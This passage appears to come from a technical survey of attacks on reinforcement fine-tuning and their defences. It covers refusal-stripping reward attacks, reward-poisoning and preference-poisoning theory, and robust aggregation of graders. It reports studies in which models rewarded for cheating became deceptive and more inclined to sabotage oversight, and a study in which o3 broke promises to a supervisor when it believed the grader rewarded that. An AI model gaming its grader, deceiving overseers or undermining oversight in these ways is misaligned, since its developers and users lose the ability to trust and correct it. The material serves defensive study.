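Four of the five models did at least as well on tests of general ability after the reinforcement attack as before it. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost six points, so the paper's statement that the attack preserves general ability is a little too strong. The supervised attack did far more damage to both Llama-3 models. On the mathematics problems, it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 81% to 52%, whereas the reinforcement attack raised it to 85%.

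Russinovich and colleagues found much the same. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.585 on six tests of general ability before the single-prompt attack and 0.593 after it. Some individual scores changed more, with instruction following falling from 0.69 to 0.59 and general knowledge rising from 0.49 to 0.55. A customer might notice such changes but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

This is probably because the model learns from text it wrote itself. Supervised fine-tuning pushes it towards unfamiliar wording, whereas reinforcement makes some of its existing answers more common. Liu and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the original model of 0.03 on harmful prompts after their reinforcement attack, against 0.18 after the supervised one. These are presumably averages per token, because a switch from nearly always refusing to nearly always complying would produce a divergence of several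 units over whole answers. On ordinary prompts the divergence was only 0.02. A platform that monitored only the average divergence would therefore have seen a smaller change from the more harmful attack.

Since ability tests miss the damage, Microsoft advises teams to run safety tests alongside them whenever they adapt a model.

### Do larger models resist better?

Larger models ended up less harmful when Huang and colleagues repeated their card-game simulation with three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The final harmful score was 37.1 for the 2-billion-parameter model, 13.9 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 11.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers infer that larger models seem to be more robust.

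The paper gives no pre-attack scores for these three models, so some of the gap could have existed from the start. Even if the larger models did change less, they may have needed more than the 50 epochs all three were trained for. A model that refuses more consistently produces fewer harmful answers for the grader to reward, which would slow an attack without preventing it.

The other experiments give little reason to rely on size. Qwen3-8B, a text model as large as the most resistant of the three, fully carried out at least 90% of harmful requests after Liu and colleagues' attack. GPT-OSS-20B is larger and lost most of its refusals in both studies that attacked it. The benchmark results for these attacks only cover models up to 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest on Tinker, so they can't show whether models that large are more resistant.

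### Rewarding wrong answers

A hostile reward can change how harmful a model judges requests to be, as well as its willingness to answer them. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. After training on the single prompt, its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and it rated 93 requests as less harmful than before.

Rewards can have broad effects even when nobody asks for anything dangerous. Researchers had found that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on examples of insecure code, began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a grader's scores alone can produce it. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini on coding tasks and on questions about health, law and car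 maintenance. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another, for comparison, rewarded accurate ones.

They then asked the models 44 general questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The models rewarded for inaccuracy became more misaligned as training went on, with significant effects in many of the subjects. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. The models also became less coherent, so the researchers used the latest version of each that still gave coherent answers at least 95% of the time.

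It is odd that a single number per answer can do this, since a score conveys only which answers to prefer, while thousands of written examples might also convey a malicious attitude in their wording. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a representation of malicious behaviour that training can strengthen. Pre-training on human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. Imitating a character who gives reckless advice makes wrong answers more likely, so rewarding wrong answers strengthens that character, along with its other habits.

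The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from GPT-4o. The researchers found an internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", in versions fine-tuned on bad advice. Amplifying the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. These versions had learned from written examples, so the experiment doesn't directly explain what rewards did to o3-mini. But the o3-mini models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned characters other than ChatGPT more often in their reasoning, including a "bad boy persona". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds support, because its researchers identified the relevant pattern inside a model before training any misaligned version.

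Wang and colleagues set up the wrong-answer grader on purpose, but a customer could produce the same one by accidentally misplacing a minus sign in a formula. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers might also use a reinforcement fine-tuning service this way deliberately. The prompts would be ordinary questions about health or cars, so even the strictest filter for harmful questions would pass them.

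Even a partly faulty grader might cause misalignment. In supervised training on 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. These thresholds may not apply to training with rewards. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o, so this damage was much easier to reverse than the loss of refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The repair used written examples of good answers, so the misaligned model didn't have to produce any itself.

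### Rewarding cheating, and learning to please the grader

The most common accidental fault is probably a grader that the model can cheat. Wang and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. Neither gave a misaligned answer to any of the 44 questions, so a platform that tested only for open malice would have passed both. But both became more deceptive about their tool use and more inclined to sabotage oversight, and GPT-4o also invented more facts about events it could not know about.

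In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid also studied reward hacking, which doesn't require an attacker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the Anthropic work as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a more general effect, reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader's rewards conflicted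 with the developer's wishes. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

Both copies then did a programming task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool but has to break the promise to finish. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for the early version were 40% and 24%.

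The late version did not learn to lie from the documents about a ruthless grader, since it had broken the promise about as often before any of this training. The 9% is striking because it suggests that the model would keep its word mainly when it believed that honesty earned reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial matters such as the choice of quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. The trend was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

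Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to make models more reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards is a good strategy under almost any reward. This explanation doesn't require a faulty grader, and nobody attacked o3. The risk to a fine-tuning customer is hard to judge from o3, because OpenAI trained it far more extensively than an ordinary fine-tuning job would.

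Their tests of models that other researchers had trained to cheat are closer to what happens with a faulty grader. When choosing between two styles of Python code, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. The ordinary Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points, and its version trained to cheat shifted by 15. Training on a reward that the model can cheat thus made both models more reward-seeking, but by very different amounts.

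## Reward poisoning: how much must an attacker change?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chose the whole grader. Research on reward poisoning instead considers an attacker who alters an honest reward, and calculates the smallest alteration that changes the learner's final behavior. If that alteration is large, a platform could tolerate some corruption without detecting it.

### Learner, attacker and budget

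The simplest model is the bandit. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of several options and receives a reward for that option only. Reinforcement fine-tuning on a single prompt resembles a bandit whose options are the possible answers. Multi-step tasks, such as tool use, need a fuller model, the Markov decision process, in which each action also affects the situation the learner faces next.

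*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) places an attacker between the learner and the source of the rewards. In round t, the attacker sees which option the learner picked and its true reward, then subtracts an amount αₜ, which can be zero. The attacker wants the learner to pick a chosen inferior option in all but a vanishing share of the rounds. The size of the attack is the sum of the absolute changes, |α₁| + … + |α_T|. In tasks with several steps, the target is a policy, which specifies an action for every situation.

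Research on defences takes the total amount of change as given and asks how much harm it can do. This total is the corruption budget, C. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, require that

Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C

where rₜ(a) is the true reward of option a in round t and r̃ₜ(a) is the reward after the attacker has altered it. The formula takes the largest change in each round because their attacker has to alter the rewards before knowing which option the learner will pick. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 100 is enough to reverse 100 scores completely or to shift 1,000 scores by 0.1.

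### An example with two answers

Suppose a hospital's grader gives accurate answers an average score of 0.8 and inaccurate ones an average of 0.3. An attacker who wants the model to prefer inaccurate answers has to close the gap of 0.5 and add a small margin, say 0.01. The attacker could lower the 0.8 to 0.29, raise the 0.3 to 0.81, or move both scores by 0.255, to 0.545 and 0.555. Each option changes the scores by 0.51 in total, but the third halves the largest change to any one score.

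The cost rises in step with the gap. If accurate answers scored only 0.4, a total change of 0.11 would be enough.

GRPO scales up small differences between rewards, so even a margin of 0.01 reverses the training at full strength, provided that answers of the same kind get similar scores.

Over a whole training run, the choice between lowering accurate answers' scores and raising inaccurate answers' scores matters much more. Suppose the grader scores 10,000 answers and the attack works so well that only 50 of them are accurate. Lowering the score of every accurate answer by 0.51 requires a total change of 25.5, whereas raising the score of every inaccurate answer by the same amount requires about 5,075.

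### Attacks that cost less and less per round

Jun and colleagues prove this asymmetry. Good bandit learners soon stop picking options that look inferior, and the number of times they try such options grows only with the logarithm of T. Because the learner tries these options so rarely, an attacker who lowers the rewards of every option except the target has to act in only a few rounds, and the total change to the rewards is roughly proportional to the gap times log T.

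The attacker doesn't need to know the true averages in advance, because the rewards seen so far provide good enough estimates. In one simulation, the better of two options had an average reward 0.1 higher than the other. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that mostly picked the best-looking option chose the worse one 6 times without the attack and 9,994 times with it. The attack also worked on UCB, a more careful learner that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried. Over ten million rounds, UCB picked the worse option all but two times. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) later reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB over T rounds to the order of the square root of log T, and proved that no attack can succeed with much less.

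Jun and colleagues let the attacker subtract any amount from the reward, but most graders have a fixed range of scores. This limit doesn't protect a bandit learner. The hospital's intruder can lower the scores of accurate answers to 0, which is still below the 0.3 that inaccurate answers receive.

A learner that trains on a fixed set of logged scores is more expensive to attack, because it never stops using the scores that the attacker has to change. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied learners that keep a separate estimate for every combination of situation and action. They proved that changing the rewards alone can teach such a learner any target policy. For tasks with a single step, their bounds on the cheapest attack become

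½ × G × m ≤ total change ≤ ½ × G × n

where G is the largest gap that the attacker has to close, including the margin, n is the number of scores, and m is the number for the rarest combination. If the hospital has logged 900 accurate answers and 100 inaccurate ones, the formula gives a cost between 25.5 and 255. The cheapest attack raises the 100 inaccurate answers by 0.51 each, at a cost of 51. Twice as much data with the same proportions would cost twice as much to poison.

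*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) limits the size of each change instead of the total. For single-step tasks, its results give an exact threshold of half the gap. The hospital is therefore safe if no score can move by as much as 0.25, but an attack can succeed if scores can move further. The researchers suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. This helps an honest customer, but a platform can't make a hostile customer do it.

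Tasks with several steps have no such sharp threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested a learner on a row of five positions, where it should walk right to a goal and the attacker wants it to walk left into a wall. Attacks are impossible if changes to the reward stay below 0.0069 and certain to work if they can exceed 0.132. In simulations, attacks also worked with changes of at most 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than necessary.

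The same paper compares attacks that follow a fixed rule with adaptive attacks, which also use the learner's current estimates. A fixed-rule attack with reward changes of up to 0.2 left the learner off target in about 9,430 of 100,000 rounds, compared with about 30 for an adaptive attack with changes of up to 1. The adaptive attack's advantage comes mostly from steering the learner towards the situations the attacker cares about. A malicious fine-tuning customer has little need for this steering because they already choose the prompts.

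An attacker can also succeed with less knowledge. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack on a series of learners that starts with no knowledge of the learners or their environment, and provably does nearly as well as the best fully informed attack. Neural networks are vulnerable too. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) corrupted the rewards in a small fraction of training steps and made several standard algorithms learn poor policies. One of these was PPO, from which GRPO derives. Their attacker knew neither the algorithm nor how the environment worked, but aimed only to cause bad performance, which is easier than causing a particular behaviour.

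### When changing rewards is not enough

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker who changes only rewards, and never those of target actions, cannot reach some targets. They studied tasks with several steps and rewards between 0 and 1. The restriction on target actions limits how much the attacker must change. A successful attack makes the learner take those actions nearly all the time, so altering their rewards would mean making changes in nearly every round.

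Suppose a coding agent either runs its tests or skips them, then submits its code. The attacker wants it to skip the tests and submit. Skipping earns 0.1 and submitting untested code earns another 0.1, while submitting tested code earns 0.9. The attacker can lower the reward for running the tests to 0, but submitting is a target action, so the attacker must leave its 0.9 reward unchanged. Testing therefore still earns at least 0.9 in total, compared with 0.2 for skipping.

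An attacker can keep the total change to the rewards small without following the rule this strictly. It could lower the reward for submitting tested code and would seldom have to make that change, because an agent that has learned to skip its tests seldom has tested code to submit. A valuable situation protects against the attack only if the agent often reaches it anyway. A provider who controls every score can ignore the rule and give each target action a reward of 1 and every other action 0.

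Rangi and colleagues also found two ways for the attacker to succeed against any efficient learner, both requiring a total amount of change that grows with the square root of T. The attacker can use rewards without a fixed range, or change the learner's actions as well as its rewards. Most fine-tuning services don't let customers change the learner's actions, but Tinker does.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether an attacker can make a learner adopt a target policy by changing the rewards only a little. It applies when rewards and the effects of actions are linear in a set of known features. The test computes the largest margin by which the attacker can make the target policy look best without changing the rewards that policy earns. If the margin is positive, the total change the attacker needs to make grows more slowly than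 T. Otherwise it grows in proportion to T, even if the learner has no special defences.

A target can be safe because the learner cannot represent a reward function that makes it the best choice. Suppose a learner assumes that reward depends linearly on length, and can choose between answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. Its estimate for the 200-word answer is always the average of the other two, so that answer can never come out best. When Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues approximated more complex environments with linear features, the test correctly predicted which approximations were hard to poison. They warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original environments. A language model can represent much subtler differences between answers than length, so this kind of protection is probably rare in fine-tuning.

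The growth rates matter because training runs are long. The table compares a run of a million rounds with one of 10,000.

| Cost grows with | Increase in cost | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| √(log T) | 1.2 times | Attack on UCB in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* |
| log T | 1.5 times | Efficient bandit learners, Jun and colleagues |
| √T | 10 times | Several steps and unlimited rewards, Rangi and colleagues |
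| T | 100 times | Targets that fail the test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, and attacks that raise the target's reward every time |

In every row but the last, the share of the total reward that the attacker must change shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. A rule such as "at most 1% of scores may be wrong" therefore gives an ordinary learner little protection in a long run.

### Learners built to tolerate corruption

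Better learners can force an attacker to change the rewards more. The usual measure of a learner's success is regret, which is how much less reward it earns than it would by always picking the best option.

Lykouris and colleagues start from a learner that tries all options in turn and permanently drops any whose average score is clearly too low. An attacker can make it drop the best option by corrupting only the first few rounds. Changes adding up to C can shift the average of n scores by at most C/n, so if C is known, the learner can be repaired by adding C/n to its margin of error. With C = 10, the extra margin is 0.1 after 100 scores and 0.01 after 1,000.

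If C is unknown, their algorithm runs several copies of the learner. Fast copies learn from most of the rounds, and slow copies learn from a small random sample. A copy that learns from one round in C should receive only about one unit of corruption, however the attacker spreads the changes. When a slow copy drops an option, the fast copies drop it too, which corrects their mistakes. The regret grows in proportion to C. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) substantially improved this guarantee, also without needing to know C.

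Lykouris and colleagues show that some loss proportional to C, the total amount by which an attacker changes the rewards, is unavoidable. In their example, two options have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the attacker changes the rewards by one unit per round to make the options look identical for the first C rounds. No learner can do better than guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 units of true reward on average, or 50 units if C is 100.

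*Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) gives a bound of R + O(√(C·R)), where R is the regret bound without corruption. For large C, this grows much more slowly than C/2, but it can hold only when regret is counted in the altered rewards that the learner receives. The C/2 example rules out such slow growth for regret counted in true rewards, and the two counts can differ by as much as C. A hospital cares about the true accuracy of the answers, so its loss still grows with C.

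Known guarantees are weaker for tasks with several steps. Rangi and colleagues cite a 2021 algorithm, BARBAR-RL, whose regret is of the order of √T + C². If an attacker reverses only one score in a hundred over 10,000 episodes, C is 100 and the C² term alone is 10,000, or a full unit of reward per episode, so the bound provides almost no guarantee.

### Working back to the true reward

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker has no budget limit but makes the smallest change that puts the target ahead by a chosen margin. Any option the attacker had to push down therefore ends up exactly that margin below the target, which is a sign of the attack. The defender considers every true reward that could have led to the observed one and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

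In the hospital example, an attacker with a margin of 0.1 would lower the score for accurate answers from 0.8 to 0.5 and raise the score for inaccurate ones from 0.3 to 0.6. An undefended learner then always gives inaccurate answers and earns a true reward of 0.3. The defence treats the difference of exactly 0.1 as suspicious and picks each kind of answer half the time, which earns 0.55. This reduces the loss from the attack from 0.5 to 0.25. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when actions don't affect later situations, no defence can guarantee to remove much more than half of the damage.

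In another test of the defence, on a chain of four positions, the attack reduced the learner's true score from 0.34 to −0.42, and the defence raised it to 0.03.

The defence depends heavily on guessing the attacker's margin correctly. If it allows for margins up to 0.2 and the attacker uses 0.3, it treats the poisoned reward as genuine and gives no protection. But allowing for margins that are too large damages honest training. If the scores of 0.6 and 0.5 had been genuine, mixing the two kinds of answer would have reduced the average reward from 0.6 to 0.55 for no benefit. A larger margin requires the attacker to change the rewards more, which deters only attackers who are limited in how much they can change. A customer who writes a hostile grader from scratch isn't trying to keep it as close as possible to an honest one, so its scores need not show the pattern that the defence relies on.

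### Poisoned human preferences

Some graders are models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so an attacker can corrupt the grader by corrupting the choices. Training such a grader is the first stage of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the grader and trains the language model on the choices directly.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how many choices an attacker has to reverse under DPO. They assume a simplified model in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing one choice then adds a constant push to the training, in a direction given by the difference between the two answers' features. To teach the model a target policy, the attacker has to find choices whose pushes together cancel the honest data's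 pull away from that policy.

Each push has length at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting. If the honest data's pull has length g, the attacker has to reverse at least g/(2β) choices. With g = 10 and β = 0.1, that is at least 50 choices.

The attacker may need many more if the pushes point in different directions. Yang and colleagues prove that reversing K choices can't produce the exact target if

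g > B × √(K + μK(K − 1))

where B is the length of the longest push and μ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the most similar pair of pushes align. With B = 1 and K = 20, the attacker can overcome a pull of at most 20 if all the pushes align perfectly, 7.6 if μ is 0.1, and 4.5 if μ is 0. Varied data therefore make an attack harder. The condition rules out every attack of up to K reversals, whatever method the attacker uses, but if a dataset fails the condition it may still be safe.

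In a test on 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, reversing seven preference labels moved the trained model about 0.224 from the honestly trained one and left it about 0.012 from the target. The researchers had built the target from seven reversals they chose themselves, so success was possible by design, and the test doesn't show how often an attacker could reach a target chosen to cause harm. The researchers' formulas don't carry over directly to full language models, where the effect of a reversal changes during training, but a similar result holds for training a separate grader if its rewards are linear in the features.

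An attacker who can only add new comparisons needs a number of poisoned pairs that grows in proportion to the original dataset, according to a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues that Yang and colleagues cite.

### When one party supplies every reward

These results are most useful to an honest customer whose grader is wrong only occasionally. If an intruder reverses 100 of 10,000 scores, the example from Lykouris and colleagues implies an unavoidable loss of about 50 units, or 0.005 per answer, which the hospital might never notice. The customer can estimate C by running a clean copy of the grader on a random sample of the logged answers.

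Even here, the theory applies only loosely, and none of these theorems covers GRPO. The regret bound of Lykouris and colleagues grows with the number of options, and a language model has an enormous number of possible answers. Their learner also tries every option, whereas a language model samples only answers that are already likely under its current policy.

A small C is also weak evidence of safety. If the 10,000 scores cover 1,000 prompts, with ten answers each, 100 reversed scores are enough to corrupt everything the model learns from ten of the prompts. The average reward would barely change, but those ten could be the only prompts that test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The damage could also spread well beyond those prompts. Russinovich and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with a single prompt. Regret measures only reward on the training task, so a low-regret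 guarantee can hold even if the model loses its safety training.

The guarantees give no protection against a malicious customer. With T scores between 0 and 1, C can be at most T, and a customer who supplies every score can reach that maximum. A bound proportional to C then allows the learner to lose everything. In the example with two options, the learner can still secure half by guessing, which matches the worst case that Everitt and colleagues proved for unrestricted corruption. The attack also takes no extra effort, because the customer has no honest reward to alter and nobody to hide from.

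The platform could try to define the true reward itself, for instance by scoring refusals of dangerous requests 1 and compliance 0. C would then measure how far the customer's scores depart from the platform's rules. But to calculate C, the platform would have to score the answers, and on those prompts it could train on its own scores and ignore the customer's. It usually can't score answers on the customer's specialist task, which is why it accepted an outside grader. To bound C on that task, the platform needs evidence that the customer doesn't control, such as scores from other providers for similar answers.

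## Byzantine-robust aggregation: outvoting dishonest providers

When several providers score similar answers and most are honest, a platform can use the honest scores to limit the influence of the dishonest ones. These methods come from distributed training, in which many computers train one model together and some may fail or cheat. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, including whatever does the most damage. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

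### Why one participant can control an average

In federated learning among hospitals, a server sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital uses its own records to compute an update, a list of how much to change each weight, and sends it back. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and begins the next round.

One dishonest hospital can set this average to any value. Suppose nine honest hospitals want to raise a weight by 0.1 and the tenth wants to lower it by 5. If the tenth sends −50.9, the average is −5. Counting some hospitals more than others doesn't help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant.

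A fixed score range limits how much a dishonest grader can distort the average. If five graders score an answer between 0 and 1, each can shift the mean by at most 0.2. But a dishonest minority can still change which answer gets the higher mean. Suppose three honest graders give a harmful answer 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 and a refusal 0.7 each, while two dishonest graders give the harmful answer 1 and the refusal 0. The harmful answer then has a mean of 0.48 and a median of 0.2, and the refusal has a mean of 0.42 and a median of 0.7. Training on the mean would teach the model to give the harmful answer, while training on the median would teach it to refuse.

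If one more grader turns dishonest and copies the two dishonest ones, the median no longer protects against them. It becomes 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for the refusal.

### Four robust rules

An update contains many numbers, so the simplest extension of the median takes the median of each one separately. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines this coordinate-wise median along with the trimmed mean, which drops the same share of values from the top and bottom of each coordinate and averages the rest. Dropping one score from each end of the example leaves 0.1, 0.2 and a dishonest 1, which average 0.43. Dropping two from each end leaves only the median. The server therefore has to trim at least as many values from each end as there are dishonest participants, but that number is seldom known.

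Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and picks the one with the closest neighbours. If up to f of the n participants are dishonest, Krum takes the n − f updates nearest to each update, including the update itself, and averages their squared distances from it. It then selects the update with the lowest average. In the example, n − f is 3, so each score of 0.1 gets (0 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.003, the 0.2 gets 0.007, and each 1 gets 0.213. Krum therefore returns 0.1. A variant called MultiKrum returns the mean of the m updates that rank lowest on this measure. With m = 3 it returns 0.133, the average of the honest graders' scores.

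Centred clipping starts from a guess v, such as the result of the previous round, and limits how far any participant can pull it:

new v = v + (1/n) × Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is the value participant i sends, ‖xᵢ − v‖ is the distance from that value to the guess, and τ is the longest pull allowed. If the guess is 0.2 and τ is 0.1, the two scores of 0.1 pull down by 0.1 each. The two dishonest scores pull up by 0.1 each instead of 0.8, so the pulls cancel and the estimate stays at 0.2.

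*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) recommends combining this rule with momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its recent updates. Averaging over time reduces the random variation between honest participants, which makes dishonest updates harder to disguise. In the paper's tests, the rule worked well with τ from 0.1 to 1,000.

### How much error a rule leaves

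To compare such rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure how well each one estimates the average of the honest participants. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible inputs and every group S of n − f participants,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average over S of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average of the group S. The definition covers every such group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. The squared error may be at most κ times the variance among the honest participants. In the example, the honest scores have a mean of 0.133 and a variance of 0.0022. The median misses that mean by 0.067, so its squared error is twice the variance. For the plain mean the ratio is about 54.

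Allouah and colleagues then bound the error of the trained model. After T steps of gradient descent with a suitable step size,

‖gradient of the honest loss‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L × (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / T

where G² limits the variance among honest updates and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. A gradient of zero would mean that no small change to the weights could improve the model on the honest participants' data. Longer training shrinks the second term but not the first.

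No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). With ten participants, that minimum is 0.125 for one dishonest participant, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. With five, the denominator is zero, so no value of κ is large enough.

Common rules have a κ well above the minimum possible. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, study the smallest κ valid for a given rule. With one dishonest participant in ten, their formulas put this κ between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum. They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum.

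*Fixing by Mixing* improves the weaker rules by first replacing each input with the average of its n − f nearest inputs, including itself. In the example, the three honest scores all become 0.133 and the two dishonest ones become 0.733, so the median now equals the honest average.

No aggregation rule can guarantee an accurate result when half the graders are dishonest. Suppose two graders score an answer 0.1 and two others score it 1. The correct result is 0.1 if the first two are honest and 1 if the other two are. The rule receives the same four scores in both cases, so it returns the same result, which must be wrong by at least 0.45 in one of them. With updates, which have no fixed range, attackers can make the error as large as they like.

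An honest majority doesn't remove the error if its members disagree. Suppose five graders give 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and one of them is dishonest. If the dishonest grader gave 0, the honest average is 0.625. If it gave 1, the honest average is 0.375. Whatever value the aggregation rule returns, it is off by at least 0.125 in one of these cases. The squared error is then at least a third of the honest variance, which matches the lower bound of f/(n − 2f) times that variance for f dishonest graders out of n. If the four honest graders had all given the same score, a rule could have returned that score with no error.

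Disagreement among honest participants can also lower the share of dishonest ones a system can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) lets the variance among honest updates grow with the size of their average, up to G² plus B² times the average's squared length. Under this more realistic assumption, guarantees become impossible once the dishonest share reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is a third if B is 1 and a sixth if B is 2.

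Attackers can exploit even small differences between honest participants. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two dishonest ones send −4 and −2. The server takes the median of all five, −0.1, and so moves the weight in the wrong direction. Such reversals become easier late in training, when the honest average approaches zero but the random differences between participants remain.

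### Guarantees for reinforcement learning

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to reinforcement learning. Each participant runs the current policy in its own copy of the same task and sends the server a gradient. The method assumes that every honest gradient is within σ of the true one, so any two honest gradients are within 2σ of each other. The server finds the gradients that lie within 2σ of more than half the others, picks the most central of these as a reference, and discards every gradient more than 2σ from the reference. This filter keeps all honest gradients, and keeps a dishonest one only if that gradient is within 3σ of the true one.

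The guarantee holds as long as fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine. For K participants, a dishonest share α and a target error ε, the number of trial runs each participant needs is of the order of

1/(ε^(5/3) × K^(2/3)) + α^(4/3)/ε^(5/3)

With eight participants, all honest, each needs about a quarter as many runs as it would alone.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot with ten participants, three of them dishonest. These three sent random numbers, acted at random or reversed their gradients. With ordinary averaging, the ten participants learned less well than a single honest participant. With the filter, they did about as well as ten honest ones. An attack designed to evade the filter made the results only slightly worse.

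In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) introduced a much more damaging attack. Earlier attacks had mainly tried to move the combined update as far as possible, whereas this one crafted dishonest updates to change its direction. It greatly disrupted training under the existing robust rules, including Fan and colleagues' filter. To defend against it, Fang and colleagues split the participants into groups that train separate policies and vote on each action. Fan and colleagues' method also relied on a trusted server, which *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) replaced with a protocol for reaching agreement among the participants.

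The most complete guarantee so far comes from Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*. Their participants jointly estimate how much reward each action leads to in each situation. If there are N participants with T observations each, and a share ε of them is dishonest, the error is of the order of

1/√(NT) + ε/√T

leaving out a factor for how rarely some situations occur. With 100 participants and a dishonest share of 10%, the two terms are equal. Recruiting 10,000 participants instead would make the first term ten times smaller but leave the second unchanged. Collecting more observations from each participant shrinks both. Maity and Mitra prove a nearly matching lower bound, so a cleverer rule could not do much better. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) had found the same pattern in supervised learning with the trimmed mean.

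Fan et al. and Maity and Mitra both assume that everyone faces the same task with the same true rewards. That assumption may suit a fleet of identical robots, but customers of a fine-tuning service want their models to do different things, so a large difference between two graders doesn't indicate that either is dishonest.

### When a plain average does better

Robust rules discount unusual updates, but when honest participants hold very different data, those updates may be the most informative. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested this with ten participants who trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. One participant falsely labelled each digit b as 9 − b. When every participant had a random mix of digits, the plain mean did noticeably worse than the robust rules. When each participant held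 only one kind of digit, the plain mean did best, though the attack still reduced the model's accuracy somewhat. A participant who holds all the sevens sends unusual updates, and a rule that discounts them makes the model worse at recognising sevens.

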